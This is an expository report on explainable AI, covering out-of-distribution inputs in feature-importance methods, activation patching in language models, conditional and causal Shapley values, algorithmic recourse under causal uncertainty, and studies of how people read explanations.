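Text offers a clearer case of an input that no training data covered. Researchers often test which words a classifier relies on by deleting words or replacing them with a placeholder and recording how its confidence changes. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines the assumptions behind this method.

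Hase and colleagues reject an earlier argument against the practice, which was that nobody could tell whether confidence fell because the model lost information or because the input looked strange. They point out that for one trained model the cause of the drop is unambiguous, since replacing the words changed the prediction. A different model, trained on such inputs, might have reacted differently.

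Hase and colleagues' own objection is that explanations based on inputs unlike the training data are "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey a different kind of information from what people expect. Someone who hears that a word was important assumes that the model learned to treat it as evidence. But suppose a language model such as BERT is trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative, and an explanation compares its output for "awful" with its output for the placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in that training, so the model never learned what to predict for it. Its output for the placeholder therefore depends largely on the random starting weights and other choices made before training, and so does the importance assigned to "awful".

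The remedy, called counterfactual training, is to train the model on incomplete inputs as well. For each example, it adds a copy with the same label that keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. Across six text datasets, average accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. On a dataset where the model judges how two sentences relate, accuracy on inputs with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

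Counterfactual training also changed the explanations' scores. On the same dataset, the best search method looked for small sets of words that would keep an ordinary model confident in its original prediction. The sets it found raised the model's confidence by an average of 1.7 points compared with the full text. After counterfactual training, the best sets lowered confidence by 14.2 points. Part of the apparent success on the ordinary model therefore came from how that model happened to react to fragments of text. This measure changed much less on the other datasets.

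The experiments support the argument about random weights only indirectly, because training on fragments changes more than the influence of those weights. The remedy also requires training a new model, so a bank can't use it to explain a decision it has already made with the old one.

Hase and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with likely words from a language model and averaging the classifier's predictions. For ordinarily trained models, accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best placeholder method, which casts doubt on the view that realistic inputs are always better. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of how unfamiliar an input is, but a fluent replacement can also change the correct answer. If "the food was ___" becomes "the food was cold", a lower predicted rating is reasonable.

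For simple text models, it may hardly matter whether the inputs are realistic. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, studied the text version of Anchors, which by default replaces words with an unknown token, producing meaningless sentences. They prove that, for a linear classifier based on word counts, an idealized version of the method selects the words that contribute most to the prediction, and their experiments on three sets of reviews largely agreed. The results also held when BERT filled the gaps instead. A linear classifier gives each word the same weight whatever surrounds it, so an unusual combination of words has no extra effect on its prediction. As in the shuffling experiments, the distortion comes from models flexible enough to treat combinations differently.

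Researchers have also shown that explanations relying on unrealistic inputs are open to manipulation.

### Replacing activity inside a language model

The same question comes up in research on how language models work internally. In a common experiment called activation patching, researchers copy some of the internal activity from one run of a model into another and check whether the answer changes as predicted. If replacing the activity for "king" with the activity for "queen" turns "he" into "she", they conclude that this part of the network carries gender. But the network may never produce the combined state on its own.

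Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that replacing individual coordinates always gives a natural state only if the natural states form a product of separate ranges. This is the swapping property of boxes from the start of the report. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, then $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural, but combining their coordinates can give $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center. They also examined three popular methods on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that all three produced states measurably different from natural ones.

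A difference may be harmless, since later layers may ignore it. It is harmful when the intervention activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, and this changes the answer. The experiment then gives the expected result through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit where this happens. They add that whether it counts as harm depends on the claim, and that it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether an intervention can control the model.

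Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four real language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so each altered model behaved exactly like the original until someone intervened on it. This is a large-scale version of the table of four models above. They ran 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and making a verb agree with its subject. They identified which successes depended on the planted pathways by switching those pathways off.

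Some methods use training to find the intervention that best changes the answer. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of one such method's successes relied mainly on those pathways. On verb agreement, the share ranged from almost none in the smallest model to 76% in one of the largest. A search rewarded only for changing the answer will use unnatural states if that is easier than using the model's own mechanism.

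Discarding the most unnatural states would not have solved the problem. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen used two standard measures of distance from natural states to compare successes that depended on a planted pathway with successes that did not. Those that depended on the pathway were further from natural states in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. At least in these networks, implausibility is therefore a poor guide to which inputs distort an explanation.

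Liu and Chen's better test limits each neuron downstream of the intervention to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. In unmodified models, ordinary interventions almost always passed, and at most 0.8% of successes in any group relied heavily on activity outside the normal range. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, when they barred the search from the direction that normally changes the answer. About 30% of its successes on verb agreement then failed the test, though without a planted pathway nobody can confirm that the mechanism was wrong.

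The low figure is evidence against the claim that unnatural states routinely spoil these experiments, but the test rarely detects unnatural combinations of neuron values that are each within their usual range. It caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases of this kind, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which single neurons left their range. The 19-year-old borrowing for a television would also have passed, because the age and the loan purpose are each within the usual range.

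*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, after three types of intervention on the model Gemma 3, the changed states pointed in almost the same direction as the originals (a cosine similarity above 0.99) and had 0.91 to 1.10 times their length. These figures offer little reassurance on their own, given what Liu and Chen found about distance. The comparison between positions in the text is more persuasive, because interventions at different positions disturbed the model about equally, but only those at one position had the effect. General disruption is therefore an unlikely cause, although a hidden pathway at that position remains possible.

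### A test for a given model

These results don't justify a general verdict, because impossible inputs matter a great deal for some models and hardly at all for others. For a particular model, one could find out by changing its outputs on unrealistic inputs and leaving everything else alone:

1. Train several other models on the same data, with different random seeds and of different types, and keep those that perform about as well on new records.
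2. For each of them, build a hybrid that returns the original model's output on realistic inputs and the other model's output elsewhere.
3. Explain the same prediction for the original and for every hybrid, using the same method and the same sampled inputs.

The original and the hybrids give the same output for everyone who could exist, so any change in the explanation comes from the unrealistic inputs. In the two-feature example, building a hybrid from $x_1$ and $x_2$ would change the scores from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5). For a linear model of independent word counts, the explanation should change little. For a box, it would be enough to check whether the original box is still fully precise under each hybrid and whether it could now be wider.

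The other models should differ in type because models of the same type can share a bias. Hooker and Mentch's forests all extrapolated similarly into the empty corners, so swapping one forest for another might have changed little and given false reassurance.

If the explanation stays the same, the objection about extrapolation fails for that model and that prediction. If the explanation changes, it depends on outputs that the data did not determine. It could still be a correct account of the original model, and an auditor who expects mistyped or dishonest applications would have reason to keep it. A record of the inputs people submit would show how often such cases arise. The test also requires a boundary between realistic and unrealistic inputs, which can't be drawn without some knowledge of how the features depend on one another.

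## Whether the dependencies and the causal graph can be known

An explanation method needs the features' distribution to exclude implausible inputs, and their causal graph to predict how changing one feature would affect the others. A trained model contains neither, so both have to come from data or from people, and any error in them becomes an error in the explanation.

### Estimating the distribution

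Conditional sampling fills in the unknown features with values from records that match on the known ones. This is easy with one known feature, since a bank has plenty of applicants aged 22. But ten yes/no features have 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 records provide about one match for each on average, and 20 features have over a million combinations. For a continuous feature such as income, exact matches hardly ever occur. One can use similar records instead, but a looser standard of similarity preserves less of the dependence, and if every record counts as similar, the result is marginal sampling.

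Computing Shapley values multiplies the work because it requires a value for every subset of known features. Eight features have 254 subsets, excluding the empty and full sets, and 14 features have 16,382.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares about 20 methods. Some assume a particular family of distributions, such as the normal, and others learn the distribution with decision trees or a neural network. A third group trains a second model to predict the explained model's output from the known features alone, which gives $v(S)$ without modeling the distribution.

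Olsen and colleagues simulated eight normally distributed features, with correlations of up to 0.9 between neighbors, and gave each method 1,000 training records. They could compute the true conditional scores because they had chosen the distribution. Methods that assumed a normal distribution were the most accurate in most settings. Marginal sampling did well when the features were independent but was often the worst method when dependence was strong. When the features were skewed and their dependence was nonlinear, assuming a normal distribution became a disadvantage. A method that assumed the correct distribution usually did best, followed by the neural network. With only 100 training records, marginal sampling compared better with the other methods.

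On real data the true scores are unknown, so the team measured the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the estimated $v(S)$. Even a perfect estimate leaves a gap, because the unknown features still vary. The measure can therefore rank methods but can't show how close any of them is to the truth. Lower is better, and only figures in the same column are comparable:

| Method | Shellfish age (7 features) | Diabetes (10) | Wine quality (11) | Census income (14) |
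|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 8.68 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Normal distribution | 1.35 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Neural network that learns the distribution | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Best method with a separate model per subset | 1.17 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| One network for all subsets (Frye and colleagues' design) | 1.24 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |

The improvement over marginal sampling was very large for the shellfish, whose measurements have an average correlation of 0.89. But a poor estimate of the dependence can be worse than ignoring it, as the last row shows for wine and income. The normal method has no census figure because it can't handle categorical features such as occupation, which most loan forms also include.

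On the census data, the best method used 35 days of processor time to explain the predictions for 162 people, and the network that learns the distribution used five and a half days. Several methods that train one model on all subsets ran out of memory, because their training table would have had 491 million rows.

### What a wrong distribution does to an image

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes how filling in pixels from the wrong distribution can create a feature that the original image doesn't contain. Many methods search for a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the classifier's answer, and fill in the rest. Suppose the image is entirely black and the method fills in the unselected pixels with independent noise. If the search selects pixels in the shape of a cat, the result is a black cat on a noisy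 background, and the classifier detects a cat. A realistic fill-in would make the surroundings black too, so no cat would be visible. The paper credits this finding to earlier work from 2022.

Realistic fill-ins can hide a classifier's fault, as they could with the handwritten digits. If a classifier recognizes ships by the water around them and a method keeps only the ship, a generative model trained on similar photographs will fill the water back in, and the classifier will label the image correctly.

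Wäldchen and colleagues point out that no existing approach guarantees how well a generative model matches the true distribution. They avoid needing such a guarantee by training a classifier alongside two selectors. One selector picks parts of each image that help the classifier, and the other picks parts meant to mislead it. The classifier's success rates on test images give a lower bound on how informative the helpful parts are. The bound also depends on how features cluster in the data, which is hard to calculate for complex datasets. The approach needs a specially trained classifier, so it can't explain one already in use.

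### Four causal stories for the same data

Even a perfect estimate of the distribution may not reveal the causal graph. Suppose education, income and savings are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.6 between income and each of the others and 0.36 between education and savings. Education and savings are then unrelated among people with the same income. At least four causal explanations fit these correlations, and the table gives the average effect of raising one variable by 1.

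| Causal story | Raise income | Raise education |
|---|---|---|
| Education → income → savings | savings +0.6 | income +0.6, savings +0.36 |
| Savings → income → education | education +0.6 | no effect |
| Income → education, income → savings | education +0.6, savings +0.6 | no effect |
| A hidden cause → education and income; income → savings | savings +0.6 | no effect |

The data do rule out some causal graphs. Suppose education and savings both affected income and had no other connection. Income would then be a collider, like the glucose reading in the breakfast example, and the correlation between education and savings would be 0, but it is 0.36.

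The first three graphs form a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same independences. They link the same pairs of variables and differ only in the direction of the arrows. More records wouldn't distinguish them, because all three can produce the same distribution of records. The fourth graph adds a hidden common cause, such as parents' wealth.

Stronger assumptions about the equations, like those in Martin and Haufe's simulations, can sometimes determine the directions of the arrows in the graph, but an analyst working with real data would have to justify those assumptions.

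### Causal SHAP

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, estimate the graph from data and build it into the scores. They start with the PC algorithm, which links every pair of variables and then deletes a link if a statistical test finds the two unrelated, either overall or after taking certain other variables into account. If two unlinked variables share a neighbor, and the test that separated them did not take that neighbor into account, the algorithm points both links into the neighbor, which is then called a collider. Further rules direct some of the remaining links, and the rest stay undirected. For education, income and savings, the algorithm would find the two correct links but couldn't direct either.

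A second algorithm, IDA, considers the directed graphs that match this partial graph and uses regression to estimate how strongly each variable affects the next. Ng and colleagues average these estimates for each link, multiply them along every path from a feature to the outcome, and add up the paths to get a total effect $W_i$. Before a final rescaling, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|}\,\phi_i,$$

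where $\phi_i$ is a Shapley value that draws each unknown feature given its direct causes. The rescaling makes the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

Averaging an effect over graphs can give a number that is wrong in all of them. If savings were the outcome, the effect of income would be 0.6, 0 and 0.6 in the first three stories, and the average would be 0.4.

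The weights also describe causes of the real outcome, not of the model's output. A feature with no path to the outcome in the estimated graph scores zero, even if the model relies only on that feature. This would mislead an auditor about what the model uses. It would also mislead a scientist if the PC algorithm had wrongly deleted a real cause's link to the outcome, because the explanation would then omit that cause.

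In the first test, smoking and stress raise a simulated risk of lung cancer and also increase coffee drinking, while coffee has no effect on the risk. The PC algorithm recovered the correct graph. KernelSHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, compared with 3.24 for smoking, while Causal SHAP gave coffee zero. Ng and colleagues also applied SHAP without the coffee feature to get reference scores, which were 5.22 for smoking and 0.25 for stress. Causal SHAP came closest to these, with 5.35 and 0.26. It also came closest on simulated heart disease data, but with a larger error. It gave sleep a score of 2.24, compared with a reference score of 3.64.

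Both simulations suited the method. Their equations were linear, and they had no hidden causes. Each graph also had unrelated causes that shared an effect, so independence tests could determine the direction of every arrow, and neither graph contained a chain whose direction was ambiguous, like education, income and savings.

Nobody knows the true graphs for the two real datasets, on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer. Ng and colleagues therefore added features in order of importance and measured how well a random forest predicted the outcome. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Causal SHAP averaged 0.8594 and 0.6271 on the two datasets respectively, and the next-best methods averaged 0.8589 and 0.6263. These leads are tiny compared with the standard deviation of about 0.02 across five runs. A feature can also do well on this test by predicting the outcome without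 causing it, so even a clear win would not have confirmed the graph.

### Knowing the graph but not the equations

Even if an expert supplies the correct causal graph, advice for a particular applicant still depends on the structural equations, and Karimi and colleagues show that a randomized experiment can't fully reveal them.

In a simplified version of their example, half of a bank's customers, chosen at random, take a savings course. In both groups, savings end up spread evenly between 0 and 10. The course may change nobody's savings, or it may turn savings of $u$ into $10 - u$, so that the people who would have had the least now have the most. Both equations predict the same results for the two groups, however many customers take part. But for a customer who skipped the course and has savings of 2, the first equation predicts savings of 2 with the course and the second 8. Urbaniak and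 colleagues add that more flexible models don't solve this, because many mechanisms can fit the same data equally well.

If a change has side effects, then, advice can come only with a probability of success. Karimi and colleagues offer two ways to estimate it. The first assumes that normally distributed noise is added to each equation, and averages over the many equations that fit the data. The applicant's record after the change, $X'$, then has a probability distribution, and the method accepts an action only if

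$$\mathbb{E}[h(X')] \geq 0.5 + \gamma\sqrt{\text{Var}[h(X')]},$$

where $h$ is the lender's score, 0.5 is the threshold for approval and $\gamma$ sets the safety margin.

The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the action's effect for people like her by averaging over people who share the features that the action can't affect. The appropriate version depends on what the noise represents. Thrift is a lasting trait, so it makes sense to keep the applicant's own value, but last year's unexpected bills are little help in predicting next year's.

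Karimi and colleagues tested both on a simulated loan model with seven features. These are the results for a lender that uses logistic regression:

| Source of the equations | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One set of fitted straight lines | 19% | 15.4 |
| One set of fitted curves | 41% | 15.6 |
| Average over many equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

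Advice based on a single set of fitted equations asked for small changes but usually failed, probably because the smallest sufficient change only just reaches the threshold, so a small error in the equations is enough to make it fall short. This lender was the worst case. With a random forest instead, advice from the linear equations succeeded 94% of the time. Every method in these tests was given the true causal graph, and there were no hidden common causes.

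### Acting on the wrong graph

*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the causal graph is known. In its opening example, the data on a mortgage applicant fit two graphs, one in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. An action that sets both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under either graph.

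They then simulated data from known causal models, fitted equations to 128 records for each candidate graph, and searched for advice to give 1,000 rejected people per setting. The table shows how many people received advice, then how many it worked for.

| Setting | Trust one graph picked at random | Must work under every graph | Must work under a set share of graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features, 6 graphs | 945, 557 | 906, 896 | 925, 882 |
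| 20 features, 20 graphs | 433, 181 | 341, 251 | 436, 184 |
| Loans, 8 graphs, no direct change to savings | 143, 121 | 19, 17 | 202, 186 |

The required share was 80% in the first two settings and 50% for loans. With three features, advice based on one random graph failed 41% of the time, while advice that had to work under every graph failed 1% of the time and reached nearly as many people. In the loan setting, requiring advice to work under every graph left 98% of people without any.

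With 20 features, advice that met the strict requirement still failed 90 times, although the true graph was always among the candidates. Errors in the fitted equations probably caused these failures, because all such advice worked in a separate test where Li and colleagues supplied the exact equations.

Too much confidence in a wrong graph can make advice fail for most of the people who receive it. In a stress test with 500 people, Li and colleagues gave 80% of the weight to a wrong graph, chosen because it exaggerated the effects of easy actions. Compared with equal weights, this raised the number of people who received advice from 205 to 258 but reduced the number for whom it worked from 162 to 38.

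These tests cover advice, and similar evidence for attribution scores seems scarce. In the two-feature example, reversing the graph's only arrow changes the causal scores from (2, 0) to (1.1, 0.9). *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* acknowledges that its scores are sensitive to a wrong graph and that errors in modeling the distribution can carry over to the scores. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) reduces the number of checks needed to establish whether the data determine the scores under a given graph, from one per subset of features to one per feature. These checks can't show whether the graph is right.

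### How far partial knowledge goes

An analyst usually knows something about the order of events. If people finish their education before they earn their current income, the second and third stories about education, income and savings are false. In the other two, a higher income would raise savings by 0.6 and leave education unchanged. Advice about income therefore doesn't depend on whether parents' wealth explains the link between education and income, though advice about education does.

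An ordering is valuable because it determines the arrow directions that the independences leave open. Graphs in an equivalence class differ only in these directions, so a complete ordering leaves at most one of them, provided there are no hidden common causes. Even without data, a complete ordering reduces the number of possible graphs on three variables from 25 to 8.

*shapr* requires little more than this, but its causal Shapley values also require an assumption about hidden causes. That assumption may be the hardest part to justify, since the first and fourth stories differ only in a hidden cause. Some features also have no natural order, because they affect each other over time, as savings and debt probably do.

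Firm rules are safer, because a rule such as "years of work must be less than age" never excludes a real person. Rules mined from data are less reliable. In the food-assistance study, the written regulations also supplied the causal arrows. But neither an ordering of the features nor a rule like the one about age is enough to work out how much an applicant's savings would shrink after a pay cut.

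### What would settle the question

A lender could learn much of what it needs by offering a random half of its rejected applicants help with paying off debt, then comparing the two groups' savings. If debt prevents saving, the group that received the offer should save more. If savings only reduce debt, the groups should save about the same, apart from any direct effect of the help. Hidden causes couldn't explain a difference, because chance alone decided who received the offer. But the result would be an average effect, and the savings course shows that an average effect doesn't guarantee the same effect for any one person.

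For attribution scores, researchers could start with systems whose causal graph is certain, such as benefit rules. They could reverse, delete and add arrows one at a time, hide a common cause, and record how often the highest-scoring feature changes. Most importantly, they could compare the resulting scores with marginal and conditional scores for the same cases. If scores from a graph with a few realistic errors were still closer to the true graph's scores than either the marginal or the conditional scores were, imperfect causal knowledge would be worth using for questions about the world.

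For an individual decision, an analyst can already compute the explanation under every graph that fits the data and the background knowledge, and report which parts change from graph to graph. Similarly, Li and colleagues recommend that advice come with a list of the graphs under which it would fail.

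## What the explanation is for and what people take from it

Advising a rejected loan applicant requires a causal graph, but checking how a loan model handles typing errors does not. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional sampling depends on the application.

They work with linear models, for which the expected prediction given some known features is simply the prediction at the expected values of the unknown ones. If the features are normally distributed, the expected value of an unknown feature $j$ is its mean $\mu_j$ plus an adjustment for how far each known feature lies from its own mean:

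$$\mu_j + \sum_{k \in S} w_{jk}\,(x_k - \mu_k),$$

where the weights $w_{jk}$ are the coefficients from a linear regression of feature $j$ on the known features.

In one simulation the model is $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, the features are standard normal and the input is (1, 1, 1). With independent features, the scores are 1, 2 and 3. If features 2 and 3 have a correlation of $\rho$, the conditional scores become

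$$1, \quad 2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}, \quad 3 - \tfrac{\rho}{2},$$

so the two related features approach 2.5 each as the correlation rises. The marginal scores stay at 1, 2 and 3.

Chen and colleagues' first application is the LendingClub test, where resetting the features with the highest marginal scores lowered the predicted odds of default fastest. The second is the search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. They took real gene-activity measurements from leukemia patients and simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. When several genes rise and fall together, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, including some that matter. Conditional scores return part of the credit to the dropped genes, and ranking genes by these scores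 found more of the true 40 than ranking by marginal scores.

But the biologist may not need conditional sampling to get this benefit. Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over related genes. Its marginal scores did about as well, and fitting it took seconds, while the conditional scores for the lasso took six hours. The simulation was also favorable to conditional scores because the drug response had no effect on any gene. If the real outcome changes the activity of some genes, those genes will get conditional credit along with the causes.

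In Chen and colleagues' credit example, applicants want to know why the bank refused them and what they would have to change. Resetting entries on a form is a reasonable way to answer the first question, but the pay-cut example showed that the answer to the second can depend on the side effects of a change. Advice about what to change therefore doesn't fit clearly into a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

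### Nine questions about one model

A finer division comes from König (2023), in *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, a dissertation on the goals of explanation. One can explain a model's prediction, the real outcome, or the model's performance, meaning how well the first matches the second. Each can be related to a feature in three ways: by changing the entry in the model, by observing the feature's value, or by changing the feature in the world. König's examples concern a model that diagnoses a disease:

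| | Prediction | Performance | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the entry | Does the model rely on gender? | Do measurement errors affect accuracy? | – |
| Observe the feature | Do men and women tend to get different diagnoses? | Does the model make fewer mistakes about men than about women? | Which biomarkers help to predict the disease? |
| Change the world | How could a patient get a healthy diagnosis? | Would the model stay accurate in another hospital? | How could a patient recover from the disease? |

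One cell is empty because changing a number entered into the model does not improve anyone's health. Marginal Shapley values belong in the top left cell, conditional Shapley values in the cell below it, and Karimi and colleagues' recourse in the bottom left. König puts none of the standard methods in the right-hand column, though a very accurate model can bring predictions closer to outcomes.

Debugging mostly requires the top row. The engineer has to change entries one at a time or in odd combinations, because faulty sensors and careless clerks do the same. In another of König's examples, the outcome depends only on feature 1, but the model is

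$$f(x) = x_1 + cx_2 - cx_3,$$

where feature 3 is a nearly exact copy of feature 2. The last two terms cancel for practically everyone in the data. If $c$ is 10 and all three features equal 1, the marginal scores are 1, 10 and −10, while the conditional scores are 1 and approximately 0 and 0. The engineer needs the first set, since the model's accuracy collapses if anything breaks the link between features 2 and 3. A scientist studying the outcome has no use for the tens.

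However, some auditing does not fit in the top row. An auditor looking for proxies needs to know how well the observed features predict one another, and whether a model will work in another hospital depends on how the hospitals differ.

### From predictions to facts about students

For scientists, Freiesleben and colleagues recommend starting with a question about the world and checking whether even a perfect model could answer it. Their example is a researcher who wants to know how students' grades in Portuguese relate to their grades in mathematics. She has trained a neural network to predict the mathematics grade from everything recorded about a student. A perfect model $m$ would return the average mathematics grade $Y$ of students with the same record, so for a Portuguese grade $X_p$

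$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}[m(X) \mid X_p].$$

The right-hand side uses conditional sampling. With marginal sampling, the two sides would generally differ.

The researcher's network is not perfect and her records are limited, so the answer contains both model error and estimation error. To get enough students at each grade, she adds copies of the records with the Portuguese grade changed by up to 3 points on a 20-point scale. This loses some of the dependence between the grade and the students' other attributes, which stay the same in each copy. Freiesleben and colleagues then estimate both errors by resampling. The confidence intervals are narrow for grades between 8 and 17 and wide elsewhere, and most of the uncertainty comes from the model. The intervals also rely on the assumption that the learning algorithm finds the perfect model on average, which nobody can test.

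Even a precise answer would only describe an association. It would not tell a school whether extra Portuguese lessons would improve mathematics grades.

### Appearing healthy and getting healthy

Advice must account for what a person can do and what would follow from it. Karimi and colleagues' recourse includes side effects on other features, but it is still designed to change the model's decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance (changing the prediction) from improvement (changing the real outcome).

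In their example, a hospital admits visitors without a recent test if a model rates their risk of having Covid as low. Cough drops can lower the predicted risk by suppressing a symptom, but they don't affect the infection. Vaccination lowers both the predicted and the real risk. Coughing and vaccination status may both be good predictors, so we can't use predictive accuracy to distinguish the two actions. We also need to know that infection causes coughing and that vaccination affects infection.

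Their method looks for the least costly action $a$ that satisfies

$$P(Y = 1 \mid do(a), \text{what is known about the person}) \geq \gamma,$$

where $Y = 1$ is the good outcome and $\gamma$ is the required chance of improvement. With the full structural equations, it can use the person's whole record. With only the causal graph, and no hidden common causes, it averages over similar people, as one of Karimi and colleagues' methods does.

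The search considers only causes of the outcome, and this also helps with acceptance. If many people take cough drops, the absence of a cough no longer means what it meant in the training data. Acting on a cause leaves the relation between features and outcome intact, provided there are no hidden common causes, so an ideal model stays accurate. The chance of acceptance is then at least

$$\frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t},$$

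where $t$ is the decision threshold. A 95% chance of improvement and a threshold of 0.5 give at least a 90% chance of acceptance. With the full equations, the guarantee requires a special predictor that also knows the person's earlier record and what they did.

König and colleagues tested this on four simulated or partly simulated datasets, with 10 runs of 200 people each. In one, an employer predicts programming skill from causes, such as a degree, and from effects, such as the number of code changes on a GitHub profile. Ordinary counterfactuals and Karimi and colleagues' method recommended only changes to the profile, and almost nobody who followed the advice became more skilled. The new method recommended getting a degree or work experience. Other models fitted to the same data were also unlikely to accept people who had followed the profile advice, whereas acceptance under the new method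 hardly changed from model to model.

These results show what can happen when gaming a model takes little effort, but not how often that is true in practice, because the researchers designed the causal models and set how much effort each action took. They also gave the methods correct causal knowledge. Improvement takes more effort, and an applicant who needs a job next month may reasonably prefer the profile advice. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when the model's task is morally questionable, but argue that an organization that promises to honor gaming commits itself to wrong decisions.

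Someone who wants to contest a decision needs a different explanation from someone who wants advice. If a model gives a visitor a high Covid risk because of their country of origin, the visitor needs to know that the risk would have been lower if the record had listed another country. They can use this in a complaint, even though it is useless as advice.

### Regions where the methods agree

The choice of sampling matters less where the methods give the same answer. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) divide the input space into regions where competing explanations agree as closely as possible. They attribute disagreement to interactions and dependence between features. Their algorithm splits the data repeatedly, like a decision tree, choosing splits that reduce the disagreement.

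Their illustration uses the model

$$f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4,$$

where features 2 and 3 are each −1 or 1 with equal chance, and feature 4 is normally distributed around the value of feature 3. Considered alone, feature 4 contributes $2x_4$ under marginal sampling. Conditional sampling adds the expected value of feature 3 given feature 4, so at $x_4 = 1$ the two contributions are 2 and about 2.76. If we split the data by feature 3, that feature is constant within each half. Feature 4 then reveals nothing more about it, and the two methods agree.

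The split also changes what the scores explain, because they now compare a prediction with the average in its own half. In the half where feature 3 is 1, feature 4 averages 1, so its contribution at $x_4 = 1$ drops to 0 under both methods. Feature 3 gets no credit in either half, although the model uses it. Someone who wants to know why a prediction differs from the population average still has to choose between the methods.

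Strong dependence between continuous features would also require many regions. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.9, splitting feature 1 at its average leaves a correlation of about 0.78 in each half. Splitting it into four equally large groups still leaves a correlation of about 0.71 in the outer two. The approach should work best when a few categories account for most of the dependence, as feature 3 does here.

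### What people conclude about the world

Even a well-chosen explanation can mislead if the reader thinks it answers a different question. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether this happens with counterfactuals. They asked 93 people to advise a friend who wants a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors, including plausible causes of a high salary (such as an advanced degree), likely effects (such as a penthouse apartment) and irrelevant factors (such as an office plant).

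A control group of 30 heard nothing about AI. A second group of 31 learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The remaining 32 also saw a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it.

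The counterfactuals raised people's recommendations above those of both other groups (p < 0.001), while the prediction alone had no detectable effect. Expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly between the prediction and counterfactual groups. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed what people thought would help Tom, but not how well they thought the factors predicted salary. The effect was small, and group membership accounted for about 3% of the variation.

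A second experiment, with 271 people in six groups, repeated the design with and without a warning. For the counterfactual group, the warning stated that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. Without the warning, the counterfactuals again raised the recommendations. With the warning, recommendations were lower (p = 0.01) and no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction.

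Even after the warning, recommendations remained higher than in the groups that never heard of an AI system (p ≤ 0.002), so the prediction itself probably still influenced people. Tešić and Hahn repeated the warning just before the questions, which is more help than most readers get. The experiments covered one familiar topic and changed one factor at a time. The second experiment replicates the first, but no other team seems to have published a replication.

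Professional experience may not prevent related mistakes. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment in which counselors at a public employment service used a model that predicted the risk of long-term unemployment. They made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature about which they held a conflicting belief. Wan and colleagues suggest that the explanation drew attention to that feature and away from others, leading counselors to give it too much causal weight.

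People are poor judges of whether they have understood. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* reports four experiments with 731 people. Participants judged counterfactuals more helpful than statements of the form "because you asked for a high amount", but the counterfactuals did not make them any better at predicting the AI's decisions.

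### Whether a label is enough

One remedy is to state with every explanation how it was made. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attribution scores, arguing that every such score rests on assumptions. For Shapley values, the two main choices to report are how a feature's absence is defined, including how values are sampled, and what the prediction is compared with. Other methods involve further choices, such as how to alter the input.

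The checklist would help a specialist see why two papers disagree, but it's less clear that it would help anyone else. König describes a study in which practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations from several popular methods. They relied mostly on superficial criteria, such as a method's year of publication or whether its output matched their intuition. An applicant looking at a bar chart is even less likely to know what "marginal sampling" implies.

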